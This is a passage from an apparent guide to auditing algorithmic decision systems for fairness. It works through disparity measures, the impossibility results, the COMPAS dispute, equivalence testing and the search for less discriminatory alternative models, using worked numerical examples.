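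| Relatives who guarantee a loan | Green: little direct effect | Red: they must pay if the borrower defaults | Red: the bank tells them nothing about the score |
| The bank | Amber: 32 good customers lost | Amber: 10 defaults | Green: explanations cost little |

The earlier comparisons leave out the guarantors. A lower cut-off for Group B would help 18 reliable borrowers but would leave the guarantors of ten more failed loans with the debt. The bank ought to know this before deciding, though it doesn't prove that the cut-off should stay where it is.

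An auditor can attach to each red cell either a measurement or a written reason for not making one. The matrix then records which concerns the audit examined and which it left out, and outsiders can challenge both.

The matrix offers no way to settle a conflict between two red cells, because the colours have no common unit. It also gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the rows. A bank that fills it in alone may forget the guarantors, or colour its own losses red and everyone else's amber. The auditor should therefore record who took part and who chose the colours, and note any disagreement in the cell.

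## Which measure of disparity answers the question?

The three ethical comparisons for the bank used the same applicants and decisions but gave different results because they divided by different groups of people, such as everyone who applied or only those who would repay. Many disputes about discrimination are disagreements about which group to use as the denominator.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to pick people for fraud investigation and later learns whether each person committed fraud, including those it never investigated. Real agencies rarely have labels this good. There are two groups of 1,000 people.

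| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases of fraud | 300 | 150 |
| People the model flags | 300 | 150 |
| True positives (TP): flagged, and a true case | 210 | 105 |
| False positives (FP): flagged, but honest | 90 | 45 |
| False negatives (FN): a true case that the model misses | 90 | 45 |
| True negatives (TN): honest and not flagged | 610 | 805 |

The base rate, the share of true cases, is 30% in Group A and 15% in Group B. The same counts yield all the usual measures.

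| Measure | Formula | Complaint it answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | "They investigate us more than other people" | 30% | 15% |
| Impact ratio | Group A's selection rate ÷ Group B's | The same complaint, as one number | 2.0 | 1.0 (reference) |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | "I did nothing wrong and they investigated me" | 12.9% | 5.3% |
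| True positive rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | "They let the other group get away with it" | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | "They open cases against us on weaker grounds" | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration | True cases with a given score ÷ everyone with that score | "The same score means something different for us" | Matches the score | Matches the score |

Seven in ten flags are correct in both groups, so an investigator would see no difference between the groups. But an honest person in Group A is 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in Group B. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, trace this discrepancy to a difference in viewpoint. Precision suits the decision-maker, who knows only the flag when deciding. The false and true positive rates are closer to the viewpoint of the people judged, who want to be treated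 like others who behaved the same way.

When a positive prediction brings a benefit, the complaints change. For a loan, the true positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom the bank approves, and those it refuses can complain, "I would have repaid and you refused me". Some lenders instead define "positive" as default, which swaps false positives and false negatives, so an audit report should describe each error in words.

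The selection rate can be calculated without labels, but it doesn't reflect who is selected within each group. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at equal rates but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The people it chose carelessly perform worse on average, creating a poor track record that the company can then hold against their group.

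### Calibration needs the scores

Calibration compares people who have the same score, so the auditor needs the scores as well as the flags. Suppose the agency's model gives each person one of three scores and the agency flags only those with the highest.

| Score (estimated chance of fraud) | Group A: people | Group A: true cases | Group B: people | Group B: true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 150 | 105 |
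| 30% | 220 | 66 | 10 | 3 |
| 5% | 480 | 24 | 840 | 42 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Of the people who score 30%, for example, 66 of 220 in Group A and 3 of 10 in Group B are true cases.

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration does not guarantee equal precision. If the agency also flagged everyone who scores 30%, precision would fall to 53% in Group A but only to 68% in Group B, because Group A has many more people at that score. The auditor should calculate precision at the cut-off the operator uses.

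Good calibration is also weak evidence that anyone tried to make a system fair. *Classification* reports that an ordinary model trained on US census data to predict income was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, though nobody had adjusted it to be.

### The four-fifths rule as a calculation

Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate for a favourable outcome is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate. The rule's legal standing in the US is now uncertain. For the benefits agency, the favourable outcome is not being flagged, and the rates are 70% for Group A and 85% for Group B. The ratio is 0.82, so the model passes, even though it flags Group A at twice the rate of Group B (30% against 15%).

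The rule becomes nearly useless when the burden is rare. In 2014, the Dutch student finance agency picked about 3.2% of students with a non-European background for home visits, and about 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. The ratio of the shares not picked is 96.8/99.5, or 0.97, which passes easily even though students with a non-European background were over six times as likely to be picked.

The difference in percentage points is the same whether the auditor counts flagged or unflagged people. In the worked example, it is 15 points either way. But it makes rare burdens look small, as in the Dutch case, where the gap is under three points. It is probably best to report the ratio for the outcome identified as the harm in the problem statement, the difference in points, and the counts behind both.

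### Why the false positive rates can't match

Suppose the benefits agency asks its developer to keep precision and the true positive rate at 70% in both groups and to make the false positive rates equal too. The request is impossible, and counting shows why:

1. A true positive rate of 70% means 210 correct flags in Group A and 105 in Group B.
2. A precision of 70% means three wrong flags for every seven correct ones, so 90 in Group A and 45 in Group B.
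3. There are 700 honest people in Group A and 850 in Group B. The false positive rates have to be 90/700 and 45/850, or 12.9% and 5.3%.

The developer has nothing left to adjust. Chouldechova gives the general formula, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If both groups have the same precision and true positive rate, only the first term differs. It is 0.429 for Group A and 0.176 for Group B, so Group A's false positive rate is 2.4 times Group B's.

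The agency can choose which measure will differ. It could ask for a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5.3% in both groups. Even if a developer could build that model, it would make about 37 wrong flags and 210 correct ones in Group A, so its precision would be 85% there and 70% in Group B. The agency could instead ask for equal precision and equal false positive rates. At 70% precision, 37 wrong flags in Group A would mean only about 86 correct ones, so the model would catch 29% of the fraud there and 70% in Group B.

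The conflict would disappear if base rates were equal, or if the model never flagged an honest person, even if it missed some fraud. It would also disappear if the model caught no fraud, but such a model would be useless. If the agency flagged only the same 210 and 105 true cases, precision would be 100%, the false positive rate zero and the true positive rate 70% in both groups. However, 11% of the people cleared in Group A would have committed fraud, compared with 5% in Group B.

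### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a corresponding result for scores before any cut-off is applied. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for honest people across the two groups, and equal average scores for true cases across the two groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

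The agency's scores illustrate the proof. If a score is calibrated, the estimated chances in a group add up to the number of true cases in that group. The honest people's scores must therefore add up to the total amount by which the true cases' scores fall short of 100%. In Group A, the scores of the 700 honest people add up to 132, and the scores of the 300 true cases fall short of 300 by the same amount. In Group B, both figures are 73.5.

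Suppose the average score of honest people and the average shortfall of true cases were each the same in both groups. The two totals could then balance in both groups only if the groups had the same ratio of honest people to true cases, or if both averages were zero, which would mean perfect prediction. In the example, the ratio is 700 to 300 in Group A and 850 to 150 in Group B. Honest people's average score is 18.9% in Group A and 8.6% in Group B.

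Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to any method of producing scores, so a human judge who estimates risks faces the same limit.

Equal selection rates also conflict with the other measures. With a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5.3% in both groups, the agency would flag 24.7% of Group A and 15% of Group B. If the true and false positive rates are each equal across the groups, the selection rates can match only if the agency flags fraudulent and non-fraudulent cases equally often. In lending, *Classification* tests the effect of equal approval rates on 2003 US credit data covering 174,047 people. When cut-offs were set to approve every racial group at the same rate, the share of people who fell seriously behind on a debt whom the lender would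 have approved (the false positive rate) was over three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group.

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of measures can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. Two groups can pass every test on the list while their data still differ in a way that another test would detect. But the proof counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, and many differences don't matter to the decision or to anyone it affects. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate that lists 20 passed tests, but an auditor can still check for one specific harm.

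### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the COMPAS risk score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to later arrests, and counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk" (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
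| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

In 2016, ProPublica called the score biased because, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have the higher-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was about equally precise for both groups. The company, now called equivant, says in its *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists' statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of higher-risk labels were correct for each race but pointed out that the wrong labels affected the two groups unequally.

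Both sides had correct figures, but for different complaints. Researchers then proved that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides, except in special cases that did not apply in Broward County. Chouldechova also found that raising the cut-off to 7, as some critics of ProPublica suggested, left a significant imbalance in the errors.

Different base rates account for most of the gap in false positive rates, but not all of it. We can estimate their share with the formula. If COMPAS had achieved the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as it did for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27.5%, leaving a gap of about 17 points. With the white figures applied to both groups, the gap would have been about 15 points. The actual gap was 21 points. The remaining four to seven points come from how the score and cut-off worked in each group,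 mainly from the much lower share of white reoffenders they flagged.

The base rates were also wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that put too many reoffenders in the dataset and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted precision but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. The same would happen in the worked example if half of Group A's honest people were missing at random. The system would wrongly flag 45 of the remaining 350, still 12.9%, but precision would rise from 70% to 82% because all 210 correct flags would remain. An auditor whose sample contains too many true cases can therefore trust the error rates more than the precision, though both are unreliable if arrests are a biased record of crime.

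Whether the unequal errors matter depends on what a court does with the label. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the expected penalties for Black and white defendants who would not reoffend differ by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 30 days in jail, a Black defendant who would not reoffend would get 13.5 extra days on average, and a white one 7.0. If the label led to an offer of drug treatment instead, the same gap could mean that more Black defendants were offered treatment they didn't need.

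For detention, ProPublica's measure was better than Northpointe's because the serious harm is locking up someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Northpointe's measure is useful to a judge who needs to know whether a high score means the same thing for every defendant, but it doesn't measure how often defendants are wrongly held.

### What to do when measures conflict

The auditor should choose one main measure before seeing the results, based on the harm in the problem statement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. In the benefits agency's case, an investigation burdens honest people, so the main measure would be the false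 positive rate. The audit would report the disparity in that rate, 12.9% against 5.3%, even though precision is equal.

The report should still print all four counts for each group, so that readers who prefer another measure can calculate it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting one measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. It cites Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

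The impossibility theorems rule out equality between groups with different base rates, but they don't rule out a small gap. An operator therefore can't cite them alone to show that a gap of the current size is unavoidable. If a better model raised precision and the true positive rate to 90% in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 4.3% in Group A and 1.8% in Group B. Group A's rate would still be 2.4 times Group B's, but the gap would shrink from 7.6 percentage points to 2.5, and 60 fewer honest people in Group A would face an investigation. As with the bank, better information is usually the first remedy to look for. Another is a milder consequence, such as a letter asking for documents before anyone opens an investigation.

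The agency could also equalise error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. This raises the same legal and ethical objections as it does for the bank, and may give one group a worse result than the model could achieve.

### How certain is the figure?

A disparity can be large but uncertain, or tiny but certain. Suppose a small employer and a large one both use a screening test.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
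|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 8 of 10 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| Women who pass | 6 of 10 | 8,800 of 10,000 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Chance of a gap this large if sex made no difference | 63% | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.41 to 1.36 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but one more successful woman would lift its ratio to 0.88. A gap of this size would be common even if the test treated everyone alike. The large employer's gap would be very unlikely under equal treatment, but it is only two percentage points. Statisticians call a result significant if it would be unlikely without a real difference, usually with a chance below 5%, so significance doesn't measure how much anyone was harmed.

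A confidence interval shows both the size of a disparity and the uncertainty of the estimate. If the auditor drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The usual formula gives only a rough interval for ten people. The small employer's interval runs from less than half the men's rate to well above it, so the auditor can learn almost nothing about the disparity from the data.

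Even when auditors have every past decision, as they sometimes do, their results are usually uncertain. They usually want to know how the system treats people like the past applicants, including next year's applicants, and the past decisions are only a sample of how it does so. An operator may argue that a complete record leaves no uncertainty, but that is true only of what happened to the past applicants.

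Each measure's uncertainty depends on the size of its denominator. In the worked example, Group B's true positive rate of 70% is calculated from 150 true cases, so its margin of error is about seven points either way. The gap of 7.6 points in false positive rates has a 95% interval from 4.7 to 10.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Testing several measures in many groups again raises the risk of false alarms. Five measures in each of ten groups make 50 tests. If no true difference existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 92%. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.1%, but this makes real disparities harder to detect.

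### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "fair"

Any operator can get a result of "no statistically significant disparity" by testing too few people, yet audit reports often conclude from such a result that a system is fair. For the small employer, that conclusion would be unfounded. Even if all ten men and only six women had passed, the difference would not be statistically significant under a standard exact test.

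In a large sample, by contrast, a disparity can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. Almost no system treats two groups identically, so with enough data almost every system will show a significant disparity.

Equivalence testing deals with both problems by reversing the starting assumption. The auditor presumes that the difference is unacceptably large until the data show that it is small. Drug regulators use this method to check that a generic medicine works like the original.

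In May 2026, Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, published an audit protocol for insurance prices based on this idea. Before looking at the data, the auditor writes down:

- the fairness criterion, the protected attribute and how anyone knows it;
- the price to compare and the legitimate risk factors to allow for;
- the tolerance, meaning the largest acceptable gap;
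- the method for calculating uncertainty, the tests to run and the sample of customer profiles.

The auditor then collects the quotes within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model, and calculates a confidence interval for the gap. The insurer passes if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass, and the auditor should collect more data.

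The same verdicts apply to selection rates. The table uses a tolerance of 0.80 to 1.25 for their ratio, which is the four-fifths rule applied in both directions. The intervals are 90% because the method tests each end of the tolerance separately at the 5% level.

| Favourable outcomes, reference group | Favourable outcomes, other group | Ratio | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.46 to 1.23 | Insufficient information |
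| 9,000 of 10,000 | 8,800 of 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 | Pass |
| 4,000 of 10,000 | 2,800 of 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.72 | Fail |
| 850 of 1,000 (Group B, not flagged) | 700 of 1,000 (Group A, not flagged) | 0.82 | 0.79 to 0.86 | Insufficient information |

The benefits agency passed the four-fifths rule as a plain calculation, but it doesn't pass here, because its true ratio could be below 0.80.

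### Thirty-four insurers

Huang and Hooker tried the protocol on car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 companies in 923 Illinois zip codes. All the quotes were for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and a Toyota Camry. Average quotes were 35.5% higher in zip codes where most residents were not white, while insurance losses there were 11.6% higher.

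An insurer's software gives the same quote every time for the same profile, so whatever the auditor's simpler model fails to explain comes from parts of the pricing rule that it leaves out. The standard formula for uncertainty treats this unexplained part as random noise of constant size. Huang and Hooker therefore use a formula that doesn't make that assumption, which made the margin of error for individual companies up to 78% wider or 31% narrower.

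The analysis adjusted for local losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. The remaining gap ranged from $34 to $158 a year across companies. All 34 companies failed the test, which required both a gap of no more than 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and a price ratio within the four-fifths band.

That verdict depends entirely on the 5% tolerance. Based on the published intervals, 17 of the companies would have passed on the ratio alone, nine would have failed, and eight would have had insufficient information. Under the four-fifths band, one group can pay up to 25% more, or about $92 on the average premium. That is a very loose limit for the price of the same insurance, though the band may be a reasonable screen for hiring tests.

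The figures don't prove that any insurer discriminated, because they describe neighbourhoods rather than customers. The loss data are also older than the quotes and don't reflect each company's own claims. The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis on similar grounds. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method.

The protocol puts the burden of proof on the firm, which seems right when the firm controls the system and the data. But a fair firm with few customers may never be able to pass. If two groups both had a true selection rate of 50%, an auditor would need about 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of a pass within the four-fifths band. At a selection rate of 10%, the auditor would need about 3,100 in each. Regulators would have to decide what a small employer with an "insufficient information" verdict may do in the meantime.

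They would also have to set the tolerance. Huang and Hooker took theirs from a draft Colorado rule and the four-fifths rule, and acknowledge that the cost to consumers would be a better basis. An auditor can at least translate a proposed tolerance into dollars, days in jail or wrongful investigations before anyone agrees to it. For the benefits agency, a tolerance of two percentage points in the false positive rate would allow up to 14 extra investigations among the 700 honest people in Group A.

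## When is a disparity justified?

A disparity can be large and certain and still have a good explanation. A model that offers extra care to more old patients than young ones may do so because more old patients are ill. The auditor has to check whether the factor behind the gap is legitimate and whether the operator could have served the same purpose with less disparity. These questions fall under business necessity in US law and objective justification in EU law.

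### Comparing people who are alike

The simplest check is to compare people who share a factor that everyone accepts as relevant, which statisticians call conditioning on the factor. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, recommend a measure of this kind for EU cases, called conditional demographic disparity. The auditor takes everyone with the same relevant attributes, R, and calculates two shares:

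A_R = protected-group members with attributes R who succeeded ÷ everyone with attributes R who succeeded

D_R = protected-group members with attributes R who failed ÷ everyone with attributes R who failed

Among people with the same relevant attributes, a disparity exists if the protected group makes up a larger share of the failures (D_R) than of the successes (A_R). If the two shares are equal, the group has the same selection rate as everyone else with those attributes.

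For example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to graduate study in the 1970s. Two departments are enough to show why the rates differed.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of those admitted | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 14.8% | 5.7% |
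| Department F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 52.2% | 47.5% |
| Both | 534 of 1,198 (45%) | 113 of 449 (25%) | 17.5% | 33.6% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in each department but at a much lower rate overall, because most women applied to the department that rejected nearly everyone. Conditioning on department removes women's apparent disadvantage.

Wachter and colleagues' legal argument starts from the EU Court's statement that the best approach is to compare the people who can satisfy a rule with those who can't. In practice, the Court has often looked only at those who lose out and asked whether the protected group forms a large majority of them. That test can miss disparities that affect minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a rule harms ten from each group. Black employees aren't a majority of those harmed, even though the rule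 harms all of them and only a tenth of their white colleagues. Comparing those harmed with those unharmed reveals the disparity, since Black employees are 50% of the first group and 0% of the second.

Wachter and colleagues also like the measure because it leaves a court to choose the attributes in R and decide how much disparity is too much. They think developers have no democratic mandate to make either decision.

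However, comparing a group's share of the failures with its share of the successes can understate the disadvantage of a small group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and 5 of those 20 succeed, compared with 490 of the other 980. The minority's success rate is 25%, half the 50% rate for everyone else. But the minority makes up 3% of the failures and 1% of the successes, a difference that looks trivial. An auditor should therefore report the selection rates as well as the shares.

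### When discrimination shaped the factor

Conditioning can also hide discrimination. In a hypothetical company, 100 men and 100 women do equally good work, but supervisors give their top rating to 60 of the men and 30 of the women. A model then recommends people for promotion based largely on that rating.

| | Men promoted | Women promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Top rating | 30 of 60 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
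| Lower rating | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Everyone | 34 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

The gap disappears when the auditor conditions on the rating, just as it did at Berkeley when the statisticians conditioned on department. But here the discrimination happened through the rating. The auditor can't distinguish the two cases from these figures alone and needs outside evidence about the factor, such as sales records that show whether the women with lower ratings sold less. The Berkeley result is also open to question, because if a university funded fewer places in the subjects that women preferred, conditioning on department would hide the effect of that choice.

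An auditor can also condition on too much. A model that never receives a protected attribute normally gives the same score to any two people with identical inputs, so conditioning on every input makes the disparity in scores disappear. Grouping students by education, age and distance from their parents would have shown no disparity in the Dutch student finance agency's risk profile, even though two of those inputs were poor predictors of misuse. The operator should have to justify each factor with evidence that doesn't come from its own past decisions, and the auditor should report the disparity before and after conditioning on each one.

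### Who decides which factors are legitimate?

In court, a judge decides. O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel (2024), in *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing*, address the same question for regulators. O'Neil (2022), in *Explainable Fairness*, sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. Choose an outcome, such as who gets a loan.
2. Infer people's groups, knowing that no method is perfect.
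3. Measure the outcome for each group.
4. If there is a difference, ask whether other characteristics could account for some of it, and argue the case for each.
5. Measure again, allowing for the factors that both sides have agreed.

According to the flowchart in *Algorithm Audits* (2025), the parties repeat the last two steps as needed. The system counts as fair once no big difference remains, and as unfair if one remains that nobody can explain with a valid factor.

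O'Neil's main example is car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio, meaning the insurer's payments for claims divided by the premiums it collects. If an insurer pays out 70 cents for every dollar of premium from white drivers and 60 cents for every dollar from Black drivers, then Black drivers pay ten cents more per dollar towards its expenses and profit. A regression estimates the gap:

loss ratio = c + β × race + error

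If β is very small or statistically insignificant, the analysis stops. Otherwise the insurer can propose an explanatory factor, such as a credit-based insurance score, and the factor has to pass a balancing test:

balancing ratio = (share of the variation in loss ratios that the factor explains) ÷ (share of the variation in the factor that race explains)

If the credit score explains 6% of the variation in loss ratios and race explains 3% of the variation in credit scores, the ratio of the two figures is 2. A factor that explains 1% of the variation in loss ratios, when race explains 5% of the variation in the factor, has a ratio of only 0.2 and looks much more like a stand-in for race. The test also needs a maximum for the share of a factor's variation that race explains, and a limit on how well all the accepted factors together may predict race. O'Neil does not specify these thresholds.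 The insurer then adds the accepted factors to the regression, and any β that remains is an unexplained disparity.

In a comment on the slides, Appel raises a case the ratio handles badly. Insuring a cheap car involves some fixed costs, so expenses take up a larger share of its premium. He thinks a regulator would have to accept the car's value as a factor even if it correlates strongly with race, perhaps because it clearly causes higher expenses. He admits the rule still needs work.

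It seems right that the industry proposes factors and the regulator does the balancing. A regulator that applies one test to every insurer can also see which ones lag behind and tighten the standard over time. But an insurer that can keep proposing factors will probably find one that shrinks the gap, because so many characteristics correlate with race, so the regulator should fix the thresholds and a deadline for proposals before anyone sees the results. It should also replace the rule that clears an insurer whenever the gap is statistically insignificant, since an insurer with few customers would pass almost automatically. The balancing test also depends on the predicted outcome being sound. In the promotion example, supervisors' ratings would predict promotions very well, so they could pass the test even if the promotions themselves were biased.

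### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, examine the model's inputs instead of its results. They start from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which a prison system defended its minimum height and weight for guards by saying that guards needed to be strong. The US Supreme Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement but rejected height and weight as measures of it, because the prison system had not shown how they related to the strength the job required.

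Their test asks whether an input still predicts group membership once its link to the legitimate target is removed. For height, the auditor uses records of existing guards and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate how height varies with strength: height = a + b × strength + error. The error is the part of each guard's height that strength doesn't explain.
2. Check whether the error differs by sex: error = c + d × female.
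3. If d is zero, height passes. If not, leave height out of the model.

A hypothetical example shows what the test is meant to detect. Six men and six women apply for a job that requires a strength score of 60. The men score 100, 90, 80, 70, 50 and 40, and the women score 70, 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10.

| Screening method | Men who pass | Women who pass | Strong enough but rejected | Too weak but accepted |
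|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum height | 6 | 0 | 2 women | 2 men |
| Muscle-mass measurement | 4 | 2 | 1 man, 1 woman | 1 man, 1 woman |
| Perfect strength exam | 4 | 2 | Nobody | Nobody |

Using height to predict strength produces errors that favour men over women. Muscle mass is also an imperfect predictor, but Bartlett and colleagues consider it unbiased because its errors don't favour either sex. The women's impact ratio is 0.5 even with the perfect exam, and on this view that disparity is justified because it reflects real differences in strength.

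Passing doesn't guarantee equal error rates, though. The muscle-mass measurement rejects one of the two women who are strong enough, but only one of the four men who are. With so few people this could easily be chance, but the same gap can appear in a large sample if most of the qualified men are far above the requirement and most of the qualified women are just above it.

Bartlett and colleagues also simulated 800 guards. After accounting for strength, women were about 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet a height cut-off of 5 feet 10 inches, so height failed the test. For muscle mass, the remaining difference was about one percentage point and was not statistically significant.

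The test assumes that the target is legitimate and that errors in measuring it are unrelated to group membership. If supervisors judge guards' strength by height, their ratings will explain height perfectly, leaving no error to correlate with sex, and height will pass. The hospital program that used medical costs as its target has the same weakness. Bartlett and colleagues suggest running the test against a second measure of the target. In their simulation, supervisors' ratings that undervalued women failed the test when muscle mass replaced strength. This works only if the second measure is unbiased.

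The test also fails to detect a cut-off that is set too high. A perfect strength exam with a pass mark of 80 would predict strength of 80 without bias, yet it would exclude both of the women who could do the job. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a US federal appeals court held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for the job. The transit authority in that case required would-be police officers to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which it admitted they would never have to do at work. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence for the cut-off as well as the score.

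As with other measures, the auditor should set a tolerance in advance. When Bartlett and colleagues simulated two million guards, muscle mass showed a statistically significant difference of 0.13 percentage points, even though they had designed that input to be unbiased. A harder problem is that the test examines one input at a time, while a modern model may combine hundreds. Bartlett and colleagues say the test could be extended to such combinations but leave the details for later work.

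### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An operator has much less justification for a disparity if another model would serve its purpose equally well with a smaller disparity. Such models often exist because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this disagreement between equally accurate models "predictive multiplicity".

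Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in each group would repay.

| | Approved, Group A | Approved, Group B | Correct decisions | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 70 | 50 | 160 of 200 | 0.71 |
| Alternative | 60 | 60 | 160 of 200 | 1.00 |

The current model refuses 5 reliable borrowers in Group A and 15 in Group B, and approves 15 people in Group A and 5 in Group B who can't repay. The alternative makes 10 mistakes of each kind in each group. It helps some people but harms others, since it refuses 5 more reliable borrowers in Group A and gives 5 more people in Group B a loan they can't repay. An auditor who recommends the alternative should disclose these harms.

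*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the one it started with. Finding the least discriminatory model is much harder. Laufer and colleagues proved that this belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. A search therefore can't prove that nothing better exists, and an auditor has to judge whether the operator looked hard enough.

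Companies vary widely in how hard they look for a fairer model. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about US lending, before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its rules. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender retrains the model without one input, measures again, and repeats this for each input. With 50 inputs, this produces only 50 alternatives, and if the lender drops postcode, the remaining inputs may carry much of the same information. A few lenders instead trained thousands of candidates with different inputs and settings, discarded those that performed more than 1–2% worse than the original, and picked the fairest of the rest.

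How much performance loss a lender will accept matters as much as its method of finding less discriminatory alternatives. Some lenders accepted no loss. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well it separated defaulters from other borrowers, because the original scored 0.50. The same interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. An auditor can ask this of any operator that keeps records of its models' performance. The business side usually made the final decision on whether to adopt an alternative.

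Bartlett and colleagues object to requiring that a less discriminatory alternative be equally accurate. In their example, workers must regularly lift 40 pounds. A test of whether applicants can lift 70 pounds once is 90% accurate, but the capable people it rejects are mostly women. A 50-pound test is 85% accurate and has no disparate impact, yet a search limited to equally accurate alternatives would exclude it. The employer should have to explain how much it benefits from the extra five points of accuracy, and the auditor can compare that benefit with the harm to the women the 70-pound test rejects.

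### Can an outsider show that an alternative exists?

A person suing in the United States has to prove that there was a better alternative, usually without the money or data to train one. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose using a handful of small models to estimate what a large one could achieve. They plot models by prediction error ("loss") and by the gap in selection rates. The lowest loss achievable at each gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the company's model lies well above the curve, another model could match its performance with a smaller gap.

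Their formula for the curve has this form, where N is the size of the model and M is the number of training examples:

lowest loss = (a term that depends on the gap) + C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/M^C₄

Model and dataset size affect only the last two terms, so increasing either lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The formula has seven constants, including three in the term for the gap. The claimant could fit it with as few as seven small models, each trained with a different penalty for unequal selection rates, and then enter the size of the company's model. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and M, but the company doesn't have to hand over its model.

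If the company's model has a gap of 12 percentage points, and the curve reaches the same loss at a gap of 5 points, the claimant can argue that 7 points of the disparity were avoidable.

The evidence so far is limited to artificial data with 10,000 people and 20 characteristics. The experiments varied the size of the model but not the amount of data, and they used far more than seven models, with three runs at each of 100 penalty settings. The fitted curves matched the results well but not perfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. The mathematical result covers only gaps in selection rates and one measure of loss.

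Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative because better models than the ones the claimant trained almost always exist. That is true of the small models, but an extrapolated curve can be too low and would then suggest an alternative that nobody could build. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that courts may not accept the estimate as proof, but they think it could at least support a request for access to the model and data, which seems the better use for it at present.

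### Do the gains survive on new data?

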